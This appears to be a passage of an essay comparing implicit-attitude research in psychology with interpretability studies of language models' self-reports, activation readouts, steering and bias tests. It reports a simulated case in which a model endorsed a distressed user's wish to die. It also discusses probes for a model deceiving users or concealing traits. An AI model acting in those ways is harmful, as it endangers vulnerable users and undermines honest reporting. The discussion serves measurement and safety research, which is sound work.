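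For safety, the average may be the wrong measure. In one of the simulated conversations, a user in distress grew attached to Llama, the reading fell steadily along the axis, and the model ended up endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind. Averaged with 99 ordinary conversations, this conversation would barely change the result. A tester who reports the lowest readings alongside the average would notice it.

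## Comparison with self-report: two attitudes or one measured badly

People's IAT scores often agree only weakly with their questionnaire answers on the same subject. *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the implicit association test* (Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues, 2005) pooled 126 studies to find out why. The average correlation was .24, so the two measures shared about 6% of their variance.

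They considered five possible causes. People might shade their questionnaire answers, lack introspective access to what the IAT measures, or retrieve different information from memory for the two tasks. The two tests might also differ in method in ways that have nothing to do with attitudes, or the underlying constructs might be completely unrelated.

Complete independence is the easiest of these to rule out, because the average correlation is above zero and agreement depends on how researchers design the study. Hofmann and colleagues traced about half of the variation between studies to design features. Agreement was higher when people answered the self-report more spontaneously and when the questionnaire and the IAT concerned the same thing. A race IAT compares reactions to Black and white people, for example, so a question about warmth toward each group matches it better than a question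 about school integration.

Agreement also depends heavily on the topic. Nosek (2005), in *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, randomly assigned visitors to the Project Implicit website to one of 57 pairs of things, with about 200 people per pair. Each visitor took an IAT on the pair and rated how warmly they felt toward each member of it from 1 to 9. The correlation between the IAT and the ratings averaged .36 but ranged from −.05 to .70 across pairs. The last two columns of the table show how far each topic was from the average on two other nine-point ratings.

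| Pair | Correlation between IAT and self-report | Concern about seeming negative | Strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice, pro-life | .70 | +0.12 | +0.88 |
| Gore, Bush | .66 | −0.83 | −0.74 |
| Coke, Pepsi | .54 | −1.78 | −1.35 |
| Meg Ryan, Julia Roberts | .35 | −1.30 | −2.07 |
| European Americans, African Americans | .33 | +1.02 | +0.30 |
| Thin people, fat people | .10 | +0.82 | −0.20 |
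| Women, men | −.05 | +0.72 | +1.13 |

Nosek found that implicit measures and self-reports agreed more when people worried less about how their answers would look, when they had strong feelings on the subject, when liking one member of the pair implied disliking the other, and when they thought their view differed from most people's.

The table also suggests that embarrassment explains only part of the gap. Few people have a reason to hide a preference between two film stars, yet agreement was about as low there as it was for race. The figure for women and men is probably due to a fault in the questionnaire, because some people seem to have taken the warmth question to be about general liking and others about sexual attraction.

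### Separate attitudes or an edited one

In some theories, people hold two attitudes to the same thing. Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler proposed in 2000 that a new attitude can form without erasing the old one. A man who grew up with a prejudice and later rejected it would report the new attitude on a questionnaire, while an indirect measure could still pick up the old one. Fazio and colleagues proposed instead that he has a single attitude. In their account, the indirect measure records his reaction as it comes to mind, and the questionnaire records what remains after he has had time to alter it.

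People need a motive to alter an answer, so if Fazio is right, the two measures should agree well among people who do not mind seeming prejudiced and poorly among those who do. In *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022) report this pattern from several studies, with agreement tending to be quite strong among people with little motivation to control prejudiced reactions and close to zero among those with a lot. They take this as evidence that people know about their bias but are unwilling to express it.

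The result also fits the two-attitude theory fairly well, because the people who try hardest to avoid prejudice are the most likely to have formed a new attitude on top of an old one. Two examples from Nosek show how small the difference between hiding an attitude and having two can be. A daughter who praises her father's terrible meatloaf is hiding what she thinks, but a white store owner who reacts badly to a Black customer, judges his reaction unfair and tries to replace it with a better one may not be hiding anything. Whether the store owner has one attitude or two is partly a matter of definition.

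The retests are harder to square with two attitudes, since an older and deeper layer should not give less stable scores than a questionnaire.

### How much disagreement noise can produce

Random error in either test makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (how much they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. If each observed score is a true score plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, then the errors add nothing to the covariance but increase the standard deviations, which lowers the correlation.

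Since reliability is the share of the variance that comes from true scores, the true standard deviation is the observed one times the square root of the reliability. Putting that into the fraction gives

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation. Take a true correlation of .60, an IAT with a reliability of .50 and a questionnaire with a reliability of .80. Then

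observed r = .60 × √(.50 × .80) = .60 × 0.63 = .38.

Even if the two tests measured exactly the same thing, their scores would correlate at only .63, so two attitudes that share 36% of their variance would appear to share about 14%.

The result depends on which reliability goes into the formula. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva, in *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical “Anomalies”?*, stress that consistency within a sitting and stability between sittings measure different things. If a passing state affects both tests in the same sitting, it counts as something they share, and the better figure is the IAT's consistency within a sitting, .80. If the question is about lasting attitudes, the better figure is its stability between sittings, .50.

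Assuming a reliability of .80 for the questionnaire, correcting Nosek's average correlation of .36 for measurement error gives a true correlation of .45 if the implicit measure's reliability is .80, and .57 if it is .50. Noise therefore lowers the observed correlation a fair amount, but random noise of this size could not reduce a perfect correlation to .36.

Part of the stable variation in IAT scores may come from general skill at the task, which the formula that corrects for unreliability counts as part of the true score. The disagreement with self-report that remains after the correction could therefore reflect either a separate implicit attitude or systematic error in the test.

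### The dispute over a separate implicit construct

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues that implicit and explicit measures reflect one attitude, measured badly. He reanalyzed data from Vianello and Bar-Anan, who had measured racial attitudes, political orientation and self-esteem, each in several ways. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) gives some of the raw correlations.

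| Measures compared | Politics | Race | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT and self-rating | .63 | .31 | .13 |
| Priming and self-rating | .39 | .15 | −.05 |
| Priming and IAT | .38 | .24 | .02 |

Schimmack analyzed such correlations with a latent variable model. In the simplest such model, the three race measures correlate only because they all reflect a single attitude, so the correlation between any two measures is the product of their correlations with that attitude. The race column is reproduced if these correlations are .44 for the self-rating, .70 for the IAT and .34 for priming: .44 × .70 = .31, .44 × .34 = .15, and .70 × .34 = .24.

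This is weak evidence for a single attitude, because three adjustable numbers can match most sets of three correlations. A real test needs more measures, and the researcher must decide what those measures share besides the attitude. With IATs on several topics, for instance, a model can include a method factor for whatever makes a person's scores on different IATs similar regardless of topic.

In Schimmack's model, the implicit and explicit measures reflect mostly the same constructs, and the low correlations between them come from measurement error. He estimates that only about a fifth of the variance in race IAT scores is valid. Vianello and Bar-Anan, the original researchers, replied with a model in which the implicit factors have some predictive value of their own. Their implicit race factor helped predict interracial contact (a coefficient of −0.12, p = .019), while Schimmack's did not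 (0.09, p = .588).

The two models' estimates for past voting are nearly reversed. Vianello and Bar-Anan's model gave a weight of 0.66 to implicit political orientation and 0.10 to explicit, while Schimmack's gave 0.11 and 0.71. The implicit and explicit factors for politics correlated at .9, so they shared 81% of their variance, and the data could hardly show which factor accounted for past voting.

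Schimmack argues that his model is simpler and still fits the data better. He also notes that in the other model, the political IAT relates negatively to the factor meant to represent the IAT method. This odd result is a good reason to doubt the other model, although a better-fitting model can also be wrong.

Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham defended the IAT differently. In Schimmack's unfriendly summary, they said that high correlations between direct and indirect measures are compatible with how many researchers already think about implicit evaluation, that plenty of evidence shows the two kinds of measure diverging, and that attitudes arise from people and situations together.

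Schimmack replied that the correlations were not high, since only one in his table reaches .50. The two sides seem to have meant different correlations. The raw ones are mostly low, but those between latent factors can be very high once a model has removed noise and method effects.

Schimmack cites a study that tested more than 3,000 medical students three times over six years. Race IAT scores from different years correlated at .37 to .40, and ratings of warmth toward the groups at .43 to .52. The IAT and the warmth ratings correlated at about .20 on the same occasion and .17 to .19 on different occasions, so hardly any of what they shared was tied to the day of testing. This supports Schimmack's view that the valid part of the IAT score is stable across situations.

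The same figures leave open whether there are two attitudes or one measured badly. Correcting the correlation of .20 for attenuation, using the correlations over time, raises it to between .44 and .50. This is still below 1, so the IAT has a lasting component that the warmth ratings lack. Schimmack calls this component method variance, while someone who believes in two attitudes would call it the implicit attitude.

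A second implicit measure with a different format can help separate these explanations. If the IAT and priming both measured an implicit attitude, they should agree with each other better than either agrees with self-ratings. Schimmack finds no sign of this in the table, where the IAT agrees better with self-ratings of racial attitudes (.31) than with priming (.24).

But priming is a noisy test, and noise lowers all its correlations, so it is fairer to compare its correlation with the IAT to its correlation with self-ratings. For race, these were .24 and .15, which hints at something the two implicit tests share. For politics, they were .38 and .39, which does not. On this evidence, Schimmack has a strong case for politics and a weaker one for race.

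### Changing only what the test asks

An IAT differs from a questionnaire in its format as well as in not asking people directly for their attitudes. A questionnaire presents statements about groups and policies, and people choose a point on a scale. An IAT presents single words or faces, each with a correct answer, and records how quickly people respond. In *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?*, Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008) use the term "structural fit" for how similar two tests are in these respects. They suspected that poor fit produced much of the disagreement between implicit and explicit tests.

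They could not test this with the IAT, which depends on response times, so they used the affect misattribution procedure instead. A photo of a Black or white man's face appears for a tenth of a second, followed by a Chinese character that the person rates from very unpleasant to very pleasant. The instructions warn that the photo may influence the rating and ask people to resist this. People can't resist it completely, and the remaining influence is the indirect measure.

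In the direct version, Payne and his co-authors kept the photos, characters and scale, but told people to rate the photo and ignore the character. The two versions therefore differ almost only in what people intend to rate. In the first study, 75 students completed both versions and then filled in two standard questionnaires on racial attitudes.

| Tests compared | Do both ask directly? | Similar format? | Correlation |
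|---|---|---|---|
| The two questionnaires | Yes | Yes | .68 |
| Direct and indirect photo tasks | No | Yes | .64 |
| Questionnaires and direct photo task | Yes | No | .25 to .26 |
| Questionnaires and indirect photo task | No | No | .24 to .25 |

The direct photo ratings agreed with the questionnaires no better than the indirect ratings did, even though the direct ratings and the questionnaires are both explicit measures. Agreement therefore depended on the format of the measures rather than on whether they were explicit. The two photo tasks correlated at .64, or about .91 after correction for their internal consistency (.71 and .69). Within that one session, then, people differed from each other in much the same way whether or not the photo task asked for their opinion.

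A shared format can also inflate agreement. People who like the ends of a scale will use them in both tasks, and some may mistakenly rate the photo when they should rate the character. Payne and colleagues ran a further study to check whether the shared format had produced the high correlations. In another, they put a reminder of what to rate on the screen at every trial. They also found that the matched tasks gave different results where theory predicted they would, so matching the format had not made the two tests redundant. The samples were small groups of students, and the studies tested only one procedure. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a .25 correlation between a questionnaire and an indirect test reveals two separate attitudes.

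### Predicting one's own score

Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair (2014) instead asked people to predict their own IAT results for several social groups, and the predictions were fairly accurate. People might have guessed well just by knowing which groups almost everyone responds to negatively. As a control, participants also predicted the scores of people in general. Gawronski and colleagues report that participants' predictions about themselves matched their own scores significantly better than these general predictions did. Accuracy did not depend on whether the researchers had introduced the IAT as a measure of true beliefs or of cultural associations.

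Gawronski and colleagues use this result to expose a common logical error. If people were unaware of the biases that the IAT picks up, their questionnaire answers would correlate weakly with it. But a weak correlation does not show unawareness, since noise, reluctance and mismatched formats would also produce one. Hahn's participants predicted their IAT results accurately, even though their questionnaire answers correlated weakly with those results.

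One limit of the study is that its accuracy figures measure how well each person ordered the groups, for example by expecting a stronger bias against one group than another. The correlations that Hofmann and Nosek studied measure how people rank relative to each other, and predicting that rank also requires some idea of where other people stand. Someone could know which group makes them most uneasy without knowing whether they are more biased than their neighbor.

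Findings like these have moved several researchers toward a one-attitude view. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva favor theories in which people draw on the same consciously accessible information for both kinds of measure, but respond differently because implicit measures give them less time and room to think. Corneille and Gawronski (2024) conclude in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* that researchers should usually ask people directly and put more thought into how they ask.

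### A language model's ratings against its activations

Martorell and Bianchi made the equivalent comparison on eight open language models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model had 100 conversations with another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty of the conversations covered everyday subjects, such as moving to a new city. The other forty covered subjects chosen to evoke a particular state, such as a rough performance review.

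After each reply, the model rated its happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9, in answer to separate questions. The researchers averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, which avoided the random noise of sampling a single digit. A rating that would have printed as "5" might count as 5.29.

They then compared this rating with the matching activation readout, taken both during the reply before the question and just before the model answered.

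Before the question, the ratings and the readouts were only weakly related. Over ten turns, the average happiness rating rose by 0.70 points while the wellbeing readout fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Ratings and readouts also moved in opposite directions for interest and focus. After allowing for this drift, a positive and statistically significant link remained in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state. In those 13, the readout explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings.

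At the moment of answering, the link was significant in 19 combinations, and the readout explained an average of 13.6% across them. Averaging only over significant links inflates both figures, so Martorell and Bianchi also averaged over all 32 combinations, which gave 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after it.

Asking the question accounts for much of the difference, because it moved the readout by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Readings at the start of two consecutive replies normally correlated at about .50. When a rating question came between them and the second reading was taken just before the answer, the correlation was about .12.

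The reading taken after an equally disruptive question, about the length of the last reply, was almost unrelated to the happiness rating. So the rating is tied to the state that the happiness question itself brings about. Psychologists know a milder form of this problem, in which asking people to report an emotion can change their bodily response to it.

Martorell and Bianchi also asked how happy the model had felt while writing its previous reply, because the original question was about "right now" while the earlier reading covered that reply. The association with the earlier reading rose by at most 0.05, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect correspondence, and stayed at or below 0.11.

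The ratings were not specific to the state being rated either. A rating was linked most strongly to its own readout in 9 of 32 combinations, only slightly more than the average of 8 when the labels were shuffled at random. A model's rating of its own state also tracked its rating of the user's state nearly as well as it tracked its rating of how "the assistant" seemed. Larger models distinguished their own state from the user's more clearly, but their ratings were no more closely linked to the readout before the question and no more specific to the state being rated. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models behind the leading chatbots.

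#### Checking the readouts by steering

The link may have been weak because the readouts were inaccurate, so Martorell and Bianchi tested them separately. They first steered each model toward and away from each state by adding or subtracting a trait direction in its activations while it ran. A judge model, without being told which reply was which, then picked the happier or more impulsive of the two. It was correct 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and state, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second test, they told a model to answer "in the happiest way possible" or the opposite, then removed the instruction before taking the readout. The readout was higher for the happy reply, and the same pattern held for the other states. The difference appeared in all 32 combinations and was significant in 31.

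They also steered the models while asking for ratings. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the wrong direction in two. Ratings differed by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points between steering away from a state and steering toward it. The readouts therefore reflect something that can influence a model's answer about itself.

But pushing a model's activations in any direction might disturb its answers. The researchers checked this in only two of the eight models, the smallest Llamas, by repeating the steering with 20 random directions of the same length as the real one. The real direction moved the rating more than any of the random ones in only four of the eight cases. In the smallest model, some random directions shifted a rating by almost four points. This control considerably weakens the steering result.

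A final experiment, on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, compared steering before the question with steering from the question onward. Steering only the last reply before the question shifted that reply's readout by 9 to 16 times its usual standard deviation but hardly changed the rating. Steering from the question onward produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. For three of the four states, the model's answer depended almost entirely on its activations while it read and answered the question. Focus was a partial exception, because steering the whole conversation before the question also changed its rating somewhat.

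#### Where the disagreement comes from

Random error probably plays a smaller part here than it does with people. Neither the readout nor the rating involved a random choice, so an exact repetition would reproduce both numbers, but a different wording might change them. The researchers used only one phrasing for each state, and repeating the same question cannot reveal error that comes from its wording.

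Poor structural fit is a more likely cause. Martorell and Bianchi built the wellbeing direction by telling the model to adopt a "warm, optimistic tone" or a melancholic one, so the readout may measure how cheerful the writing sounds. They acknowledge that it could be closer to expressed emotion than to an internal state. For the rating, the model has to choose a digit that sums up how happy it is. A model could write cheerfully because its training rewarded cheerful writing, and choose its digit by an unrelated rule for answering questions about feelings.

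The readout agrees more closely with self-report at the moment of answering, but by then the activations are already producing the digit, so the readout may partly detect the number the model is about to write.

### What a gap can show by itself

When a model rates itself as honest on a questionnaire but its readout suggests otherwise, the two numbers have different units, and a raw readout means little on its own. Payne and colleagues warned against comparing raw levels even between their two photo tasks, which used the same four-point scale, because people rate an unfamiliar written character closer to the middle than a human face. Showing a gap requires comparing many versions of a model, or many conversations, and finding that the ones with higher self-ratings are not the ones with higher readouts.

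Such a result means that the questionnaire cannot substitute for the readout and that at least one of them measures honesty poorly in that setting, though it does not show which. Martorell and Bianchi's steering tests give some reason to trust their readouts more than the ratings, but mainly as measures of how a reply sounds, so a readout for honesty would need its own tests.

A gap between self-report and activations is also poor evidence of concealment. A better test would vary the model's reasons to look good, much as psychologists compared people with more and less motivation to control prejudice. If GPT-4's answers became more socially desirable as it saw more questionnaire items, while a readout taken before the questions stayed the same, the increase would have come from the answering. Even then, the model might be following a habit from training rather than hiding something it could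 otherwise report.

A gap also does not show that the model lacks access to the trait. To test for access with Hahn's method, a tester could explain what the readout measures and ask the model to predict its own reading. A second model that sees the same conversation should also predict that reading, because anything it can guess from the text can be predicted without access to the first model's internal states.

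## Own attitude or knowledge of a common association

Fast sorting on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) shows that two ideas are linked in a person's memory, but the person may only know that other people connect them. Olson and Fazio (2004), in *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test*, illustrate this objection with a peanut allergy. Someone with a severe allergy may gag at the sight of peanuts and still know that most people enjoy them. On a peanut IAT, that knowledge could help them sort "peanut" and pleasant words with the same key, and their score would suggest that they like peanuts.

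Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, had already proposed that IAT scores reflect the associations people meet in their environment rather than the ones they endorse. On this view, a score in favor of white people may show only that a person lives in a society that speaks worse of Black people. This would also explain why Black Americans, as Olson and Fazio point out, favor their own group on other measures, including other implicit ones, but not on the race IAT.

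### Apples and candy bars

Karpinski and Hilton tested the idea on apples and candy bars. Americans hear many bad things about candy bars and almost none about apples, whatever they like to eat themselves. Eighty-one students took an IAT on the two foods, and 40 of them also rated both on questionnaires. Each student then chose between a Red Delicious apple and a small Snickers bar. More than 90% of the IAT scores favored apples, but on a warmth rating, as many students preferred candy bars as apples, and slightly more than half took the Snickers. The questionnaires predicted the students' choices, but the IAT did not.

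With only 40 people in the experiment, a correlation had to reach about .31 to be statistically significant, so a modest link between the IAT and the questionnaires could easily have gone undetected. Everyone also sorted apples with pleasant words first, and that order probably explains part of the preference for apples.

In another experiment, Karpinski and Hilton tried to change the associations. Students took an IAT about young and old people, then looked at 200 word pairs in what they thought was a memory task. Half saw "elderly" paired with words such as "cheer" and "youth" with words such as "filth", and the other half saw the opposite. When they retook the IAT, the students who had seen "elderly" with good words showed less bias toward youth, and the others showed no change. The two groups gave similar questionnaire answers.

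This result is fragile too, because the effect was significant under the main scoring method (p = .035) but not under two reasonable alternatives (p = .08 and .09). Even a solid effect would fit both sides' theories. Uhlmann, Poehlman and Nosek (2012), in *Automatic Associations*, point out that researchers who think the IAT measures implicit attitudes also expect the environment to strongly influence those attitudes.

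### The personalized IAT

Olson and Fazio call what the allergic person knows about peanuts an extrapersonal association, meaning information in memory that doesn't contribute to the person's own evaluation. An association the person rejects can still be personal in their sense. Someone may automatically dislike a group and disapprove of that feeling. Karpinski and Hilton would separate the dislike from what the person endorses, but Olson and Fazio still count it as a personal attitude because it shapes how the person reacts.

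Olson and Fazio suspected that the design of the IAT encourages people to use extrapersonal associations, which people know about but which don't shape their own attitudes. The labels "Pleasant" and "Unpleasant" suggest that there is a right answer, and a red X marks each mistake. The test also uses words that nearly everyone agrees on, such as "freedom" and "murder". So they made a personalized version with the labels "I like" and "I don't like", words that students disagree about, such as "coffee" and "football", and no red X.

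In the first experiment, 73 students took both versions of a race IAT. The bias in favor of white people was smaller on the personalized version, with a D of 0.36 instead of 0.48 (under a slightly modified scoring rule). The second experiment gave the two versions to different students and used the same words in both, changing only the labels and the error marks. The bias on the personalized version was again smaller in milliseconds (167 instead of 209), but the difference in D scores (0.46 instead of 0.51) could have been due to chance.

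The difference was much larger for apples and candy bars. Among 59 students, the personalized IAT correlated at .69 with a combined questionnaire score, while the standard IAT correlated at .09. The personalized version also matched questionnaires about George W. Bush and Al Gore more closely.

A test can agree better with self-report because it has improved or because it has become a kind of self-report. *Personalizing the Implicit Association Test Increases Explicit Evaluation of Target Concepts* argues for the second explanation, based on studies with 15,667 people in total. With the labels "I like" and "I don't like", people became more likely to judge whether they liked the faces instead of sorting them by race, which means they were partly reporting their own attitudes.

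Olson and Fazio's error rates count somewhat against the idea that students sorted the names by whether they liked them. A student who pressed "I like" for a Black name when the rule put Black names with "I don't like" would have made an error. Yet students sorted the names correctly 92% of the time on the personalized version and 93% on the standard one. They could still have judged each name before applying the rule, which would affect their speed without adding many errors.

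### Can culture and person be separated?

Defenders of the IAT doubt that there is a single culture for it to measure. Nosek and Hansen, in *The associations in our heads belong to us*, asked people how warmly they felt toward Black and white Americans, and how warmly they thought the average person felt. Answers about the average person varied more (standard deviation 2.14) than answers about people's own feelings (1.89). If people disagree this much about what others in their culture think, the IAT can't be measuring one shared view.

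Across 158 samples with 107,709 people in total, IAT scores were related to how people thought others in their culture felt, but people's own stated attitudes accounted for the relationship. This could happen because people tend to assume that others share their tastes, so someone who likes peanuts both scores high on a peanut IAT and thinks peanuts are popular.

This is good evidence that the IAT doesn't simply measure people's beliefs about their culture. It is weaker evidence against Karpinski and Hilton's theory, which concerns what people have been exposed to. Nosek and Hansen suggest that people can't identify the associations they formed through living in a culture by introspection. If so, asking about the average person's feelings is a poor way to measure that exposure.

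Nosek and Hansen also argue that a person's associations are their own, wherever they came from. Disowning an association takes deliberate effort, which people routinely make on a questionnaire but not on a speeded test. Mahzarin Banaji had similarly argued in 2001 that it makes little sense to separate the personal from the cultural, because people are products of their culture. Olson and Fazio agree that culture shapes everyone, but they need only the narrower claim that a person's attitude can differ from the one they know to be common, as when someone loves pickled herring but knows that many others don't.

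How much this distinction matters depends on how the score is used. An interviewer who has absorbed a negative association might treat Black applicants worse even while disagreeing with it, so a researcher predicting how applicants are treated has reason to measure the association either way. But telling the interviewer that they dislike Black people is a claim about their own attitude, which the standard IAT can't separate from knowledge they would never act on.

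### Associations without a person

A computer program can show the same associations without having any attitudes. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) studied word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. They took word lists from earlier psychology studies, mostly IATs, and checked, for example, whether flower names were closer than insect names to pleasant words. They tested ten associations and found the same biases the original studies had found in people, according to Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*.

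Ordinary text contains enough information to reproduce the average IAT result, as Karpinski and Hilton's theory would predict. But people with attitudes wrote that text, so the finding doesn't show whether a human test taker is drawing on an attitude or on what they have read. It also doesn't explain why one person scores higher than another, since each set of word vectors gives only one result per association.

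Chatbots learn from text as well, but companies then train them further to be helpful and to avoid offensive answers. Researchers call the result an aligned model and the version before this training a base model. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave aligned models names such as Julia and Ben and a list of words such as "home" and "work", and had them write a name next to each word. They report that the models still tended to produce stereotyped pairs, despite being trained to avoid expressing stereotypes.

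The task has no correct answers, so a model that must put some name next to "home" may choose the pairing that is most common in text, as a person might when guessing what a quiz writer had in mind. The result shows that the training did not remove the association, or at least did not stop the models from using it. It doesn't show that a model holds the stereotype as an opinion, or that its stated rejection of stereotypes is insincere.

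To get a closer equivalent of response time, Lee and Lai counted the tokens that reasoning models write in intermediate steps before they answer. For example, a model might be told to always put men with family and women with career, then asked to sort the name "Steve". OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. Three other models mostly showed the same pattern, but on the race and gender tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Claude also mentioned the IAT by name in about 16% of its reasoning, though Lee and Lai did not find that this explained the reversal.

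### Looking inside an aligned model

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) investigated why a model can reject stereotypes when asked about them and still produce them when pairing words. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 on 9,232 prompts. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts had the model match the words itself. The aligned 70-billion-parameter model gave biased answers to 8.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 49.6% for the base model. But on the implicit prompts, the aligned model paired "black" with the negative words 91.4% of the time and the base model did so 64.1% of the time. Random matching would give 50%.

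To see how the models represented the words, the researchers used activation patching, which involves running a model on one text, saving some of its activations, and inserting them into a run on another text. The rest of the second text stays the same, so any change in the output comes from the inserted activations.

Here the second text was a question about whether a placeholder word referred to race or to color. Sun and colleagues first measured the probability that the model would answer "race" or "color" with nothing inserted. They then replaced the placeholder's activations with those for "black" or "white" from one of the implicit prompts, repeated this at every layer, and averaged the changes in probability across layers. Their race-blind score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race". If patching raises "color" by 0.25 and "race" by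 0.05, the score is 0.20. A positive score means that the model represents the word more as a color.

| Words in the implicit prompt | Stereotyped pairings, aligned 70B model | Race-blind score, aligned 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 91.4% | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", marked as colors | 93.6% | 0.189 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | 38.5% | −0.345 |

In the aligned model, plain "black" and "white" were almost indistinguishable from words marked as colors. The base model's scores were close to zero, so it represented both meanings.

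Sun and colleagues think that alignment training makes a model careful about race only when the model represents race. They tested this by replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with activations from a phrase that was clearly about race. This reduced the share of stereotyped pairings in the 8-billion-parameter model from 97.3% to 71.2%, and it worked best in the early layers.

Their results also allow a less worrying explanation. If the aligned model treats "black" as a color, some of its pairings may be about the color. English has many negative phrases containing "black", such as "black market", and a revolver is more likely to be black than white. When the prompts used names, which clearly refer to people, the share of stereotyped pairings fell below 50%. Both explanations predict that making the model represent race would reduce the pairings, so the patching doesn't show which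 is right. In either case, the 91.4% is a poor estimate of how the model would treat a Black person.

### Refusals and errors

Refusals can also distort these tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 21% of Lee and Lai's trials, and 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype. A researcher who counted refusals as mistakes could confuse caution with bias. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, therefore estimated how often a model gave a valid answer separately from how often its valid answers sorted words correctly. They define interference as the difference in accuracy, among valid answers, between pairings that fit the stereotype and pairings that did not.

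They tested three models released in 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. All three gave valid answers more than 98% of the time.

| Model | Interference, gender and career | Interference, gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 percentage points | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each block had 80 words, so even the largest effect amounts to about seven extra mistakes. The 95% interval for that effect runs from 2.6 to 17.3 points, and the intervals for GPT-5 include zero.

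Cohen and Kincaid conclude that training can substantially reduce interference, but they warn that a lack of interference does not prove a model neutral. This matters because the models had a clear rule and no time limit. A person taking an IAT with no time limit would also make few errors, whatever their associations. A model that follows the rule almost perfectly might still produce stereotyped pairs on a task like Bai's, where no rule specifies which name goes with which word.

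### Representing a trait and having it

The same question arises for trait directions. A language model must represent deceit to write a convincing swindler, summarize a fraud trial or notice that a user is lying. A high reading on a "deceitful" direction might therefore come from the topic, the user or a character in a story. A model represents a trait if its activations carry information about that trait in someone or something, but it has the trait if it tends to act that way across many situations and something inside it helps produce that behavior.

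Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, show how much a model can encode about traits. They used millions of ratings of fictional characters by volunteers, on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave", to calculate for every pair of traits whether characters who were high on one tended to be high on the other. They then built a direction for each trait in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, by having it play characters known for that trait, and calculated how similar each pair of directions was. The two sets of results, for 385 traits, correlated at .77. The correlation was still .71 after they removed groups of near-synonyms such as "kind" and "caring", which could have inflated it.

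Next they tested the directions on dialogue by giving Qwen the quoted lines of 256 characters it had not played, projecting its activations onto the trait directions, and comparing the results with the human ratings. The median correlation was .33 over all traits and .40 over the 195 traits where the model's structure best matched people's. For Michael Corleone, the mafia boss in *The Godfather*, it was .77 over those 195 traits. Qwen was only processing Corleone's lines, so the correlation doesn't show that it had acquired his personality.

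About 7% of the characters had a negative correlation. These tended to be characters whose way of talking hides what they are like. Little John's blunt lines scored as cold, although the volunteers saw him as a warm companion. So even as a measure of a character, the readout mostly reflects how that character talks. Geng and colleagues note that they did not test whether Qwen uses this structure when it produces its own behavior.

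A model's own traits are hard to identify partly because the model is always playing some role. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model played an evil persona, the reading for phishing was high. The direction tracked the preferences of whichever character the model was playing, so a reading taken during role-play is weak evidence about the usual assistant. For most purposes, the model's "own" trait has to mean the trait of the assistant that people ordinarily talk to.

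A model's knowledge of a character can also become a trait of the assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on stories whose characters had odd habits, such as mentioning bees whenever someone told them not to do something. The assistant picked up traits from the characters, especially those it resembled. When a prompt made it sarcastic, sarcastic characters had more influence. This is close to Banaji's point that culture becomes part of the person, but with a model, researchers can choose the training text and check whether the habit appears in the assistant's replies.

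### Telling the two apart

One check is to keep the topic the same and change who has the trait. For deceit, a tester could write four kinds of conversation about the same business deal:

- The model accurately summarizes a news story about a fraud.
- The user lies, and the model answers honestly.
- The model writes lines for a con man in a play.
- The model misleads the user on its own account.

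A readout of the model's own deceit should be high only in the last kind. If it is high in all four, it tracks the topic of deceit. If it is high only in the last two, it may track the writing of false statements, whether or not they are the model's own. The tester can also remove whatever the direction shares with a control task, though this may remove part of the trait too.

Steering shows whether a direction can affect what the model does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares steering versions of OLMo-3 with a trait direction to steering them with two controls, a random direction of the same size and a direction built from the same data with the labels shuffled. The real directions changed the trait 3 to 10 times as much as the controls, which had almost no effect. This rules out the possibility that any push would have worked. It doesn't show that the model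 uses the direction without steering, since steering might make the model act out a character it knows about. Subtracting the direction during ordinary conversations is a better test of whether the model uses it. If the model has the trait and the direction helps produce it, the behavior should become less common.

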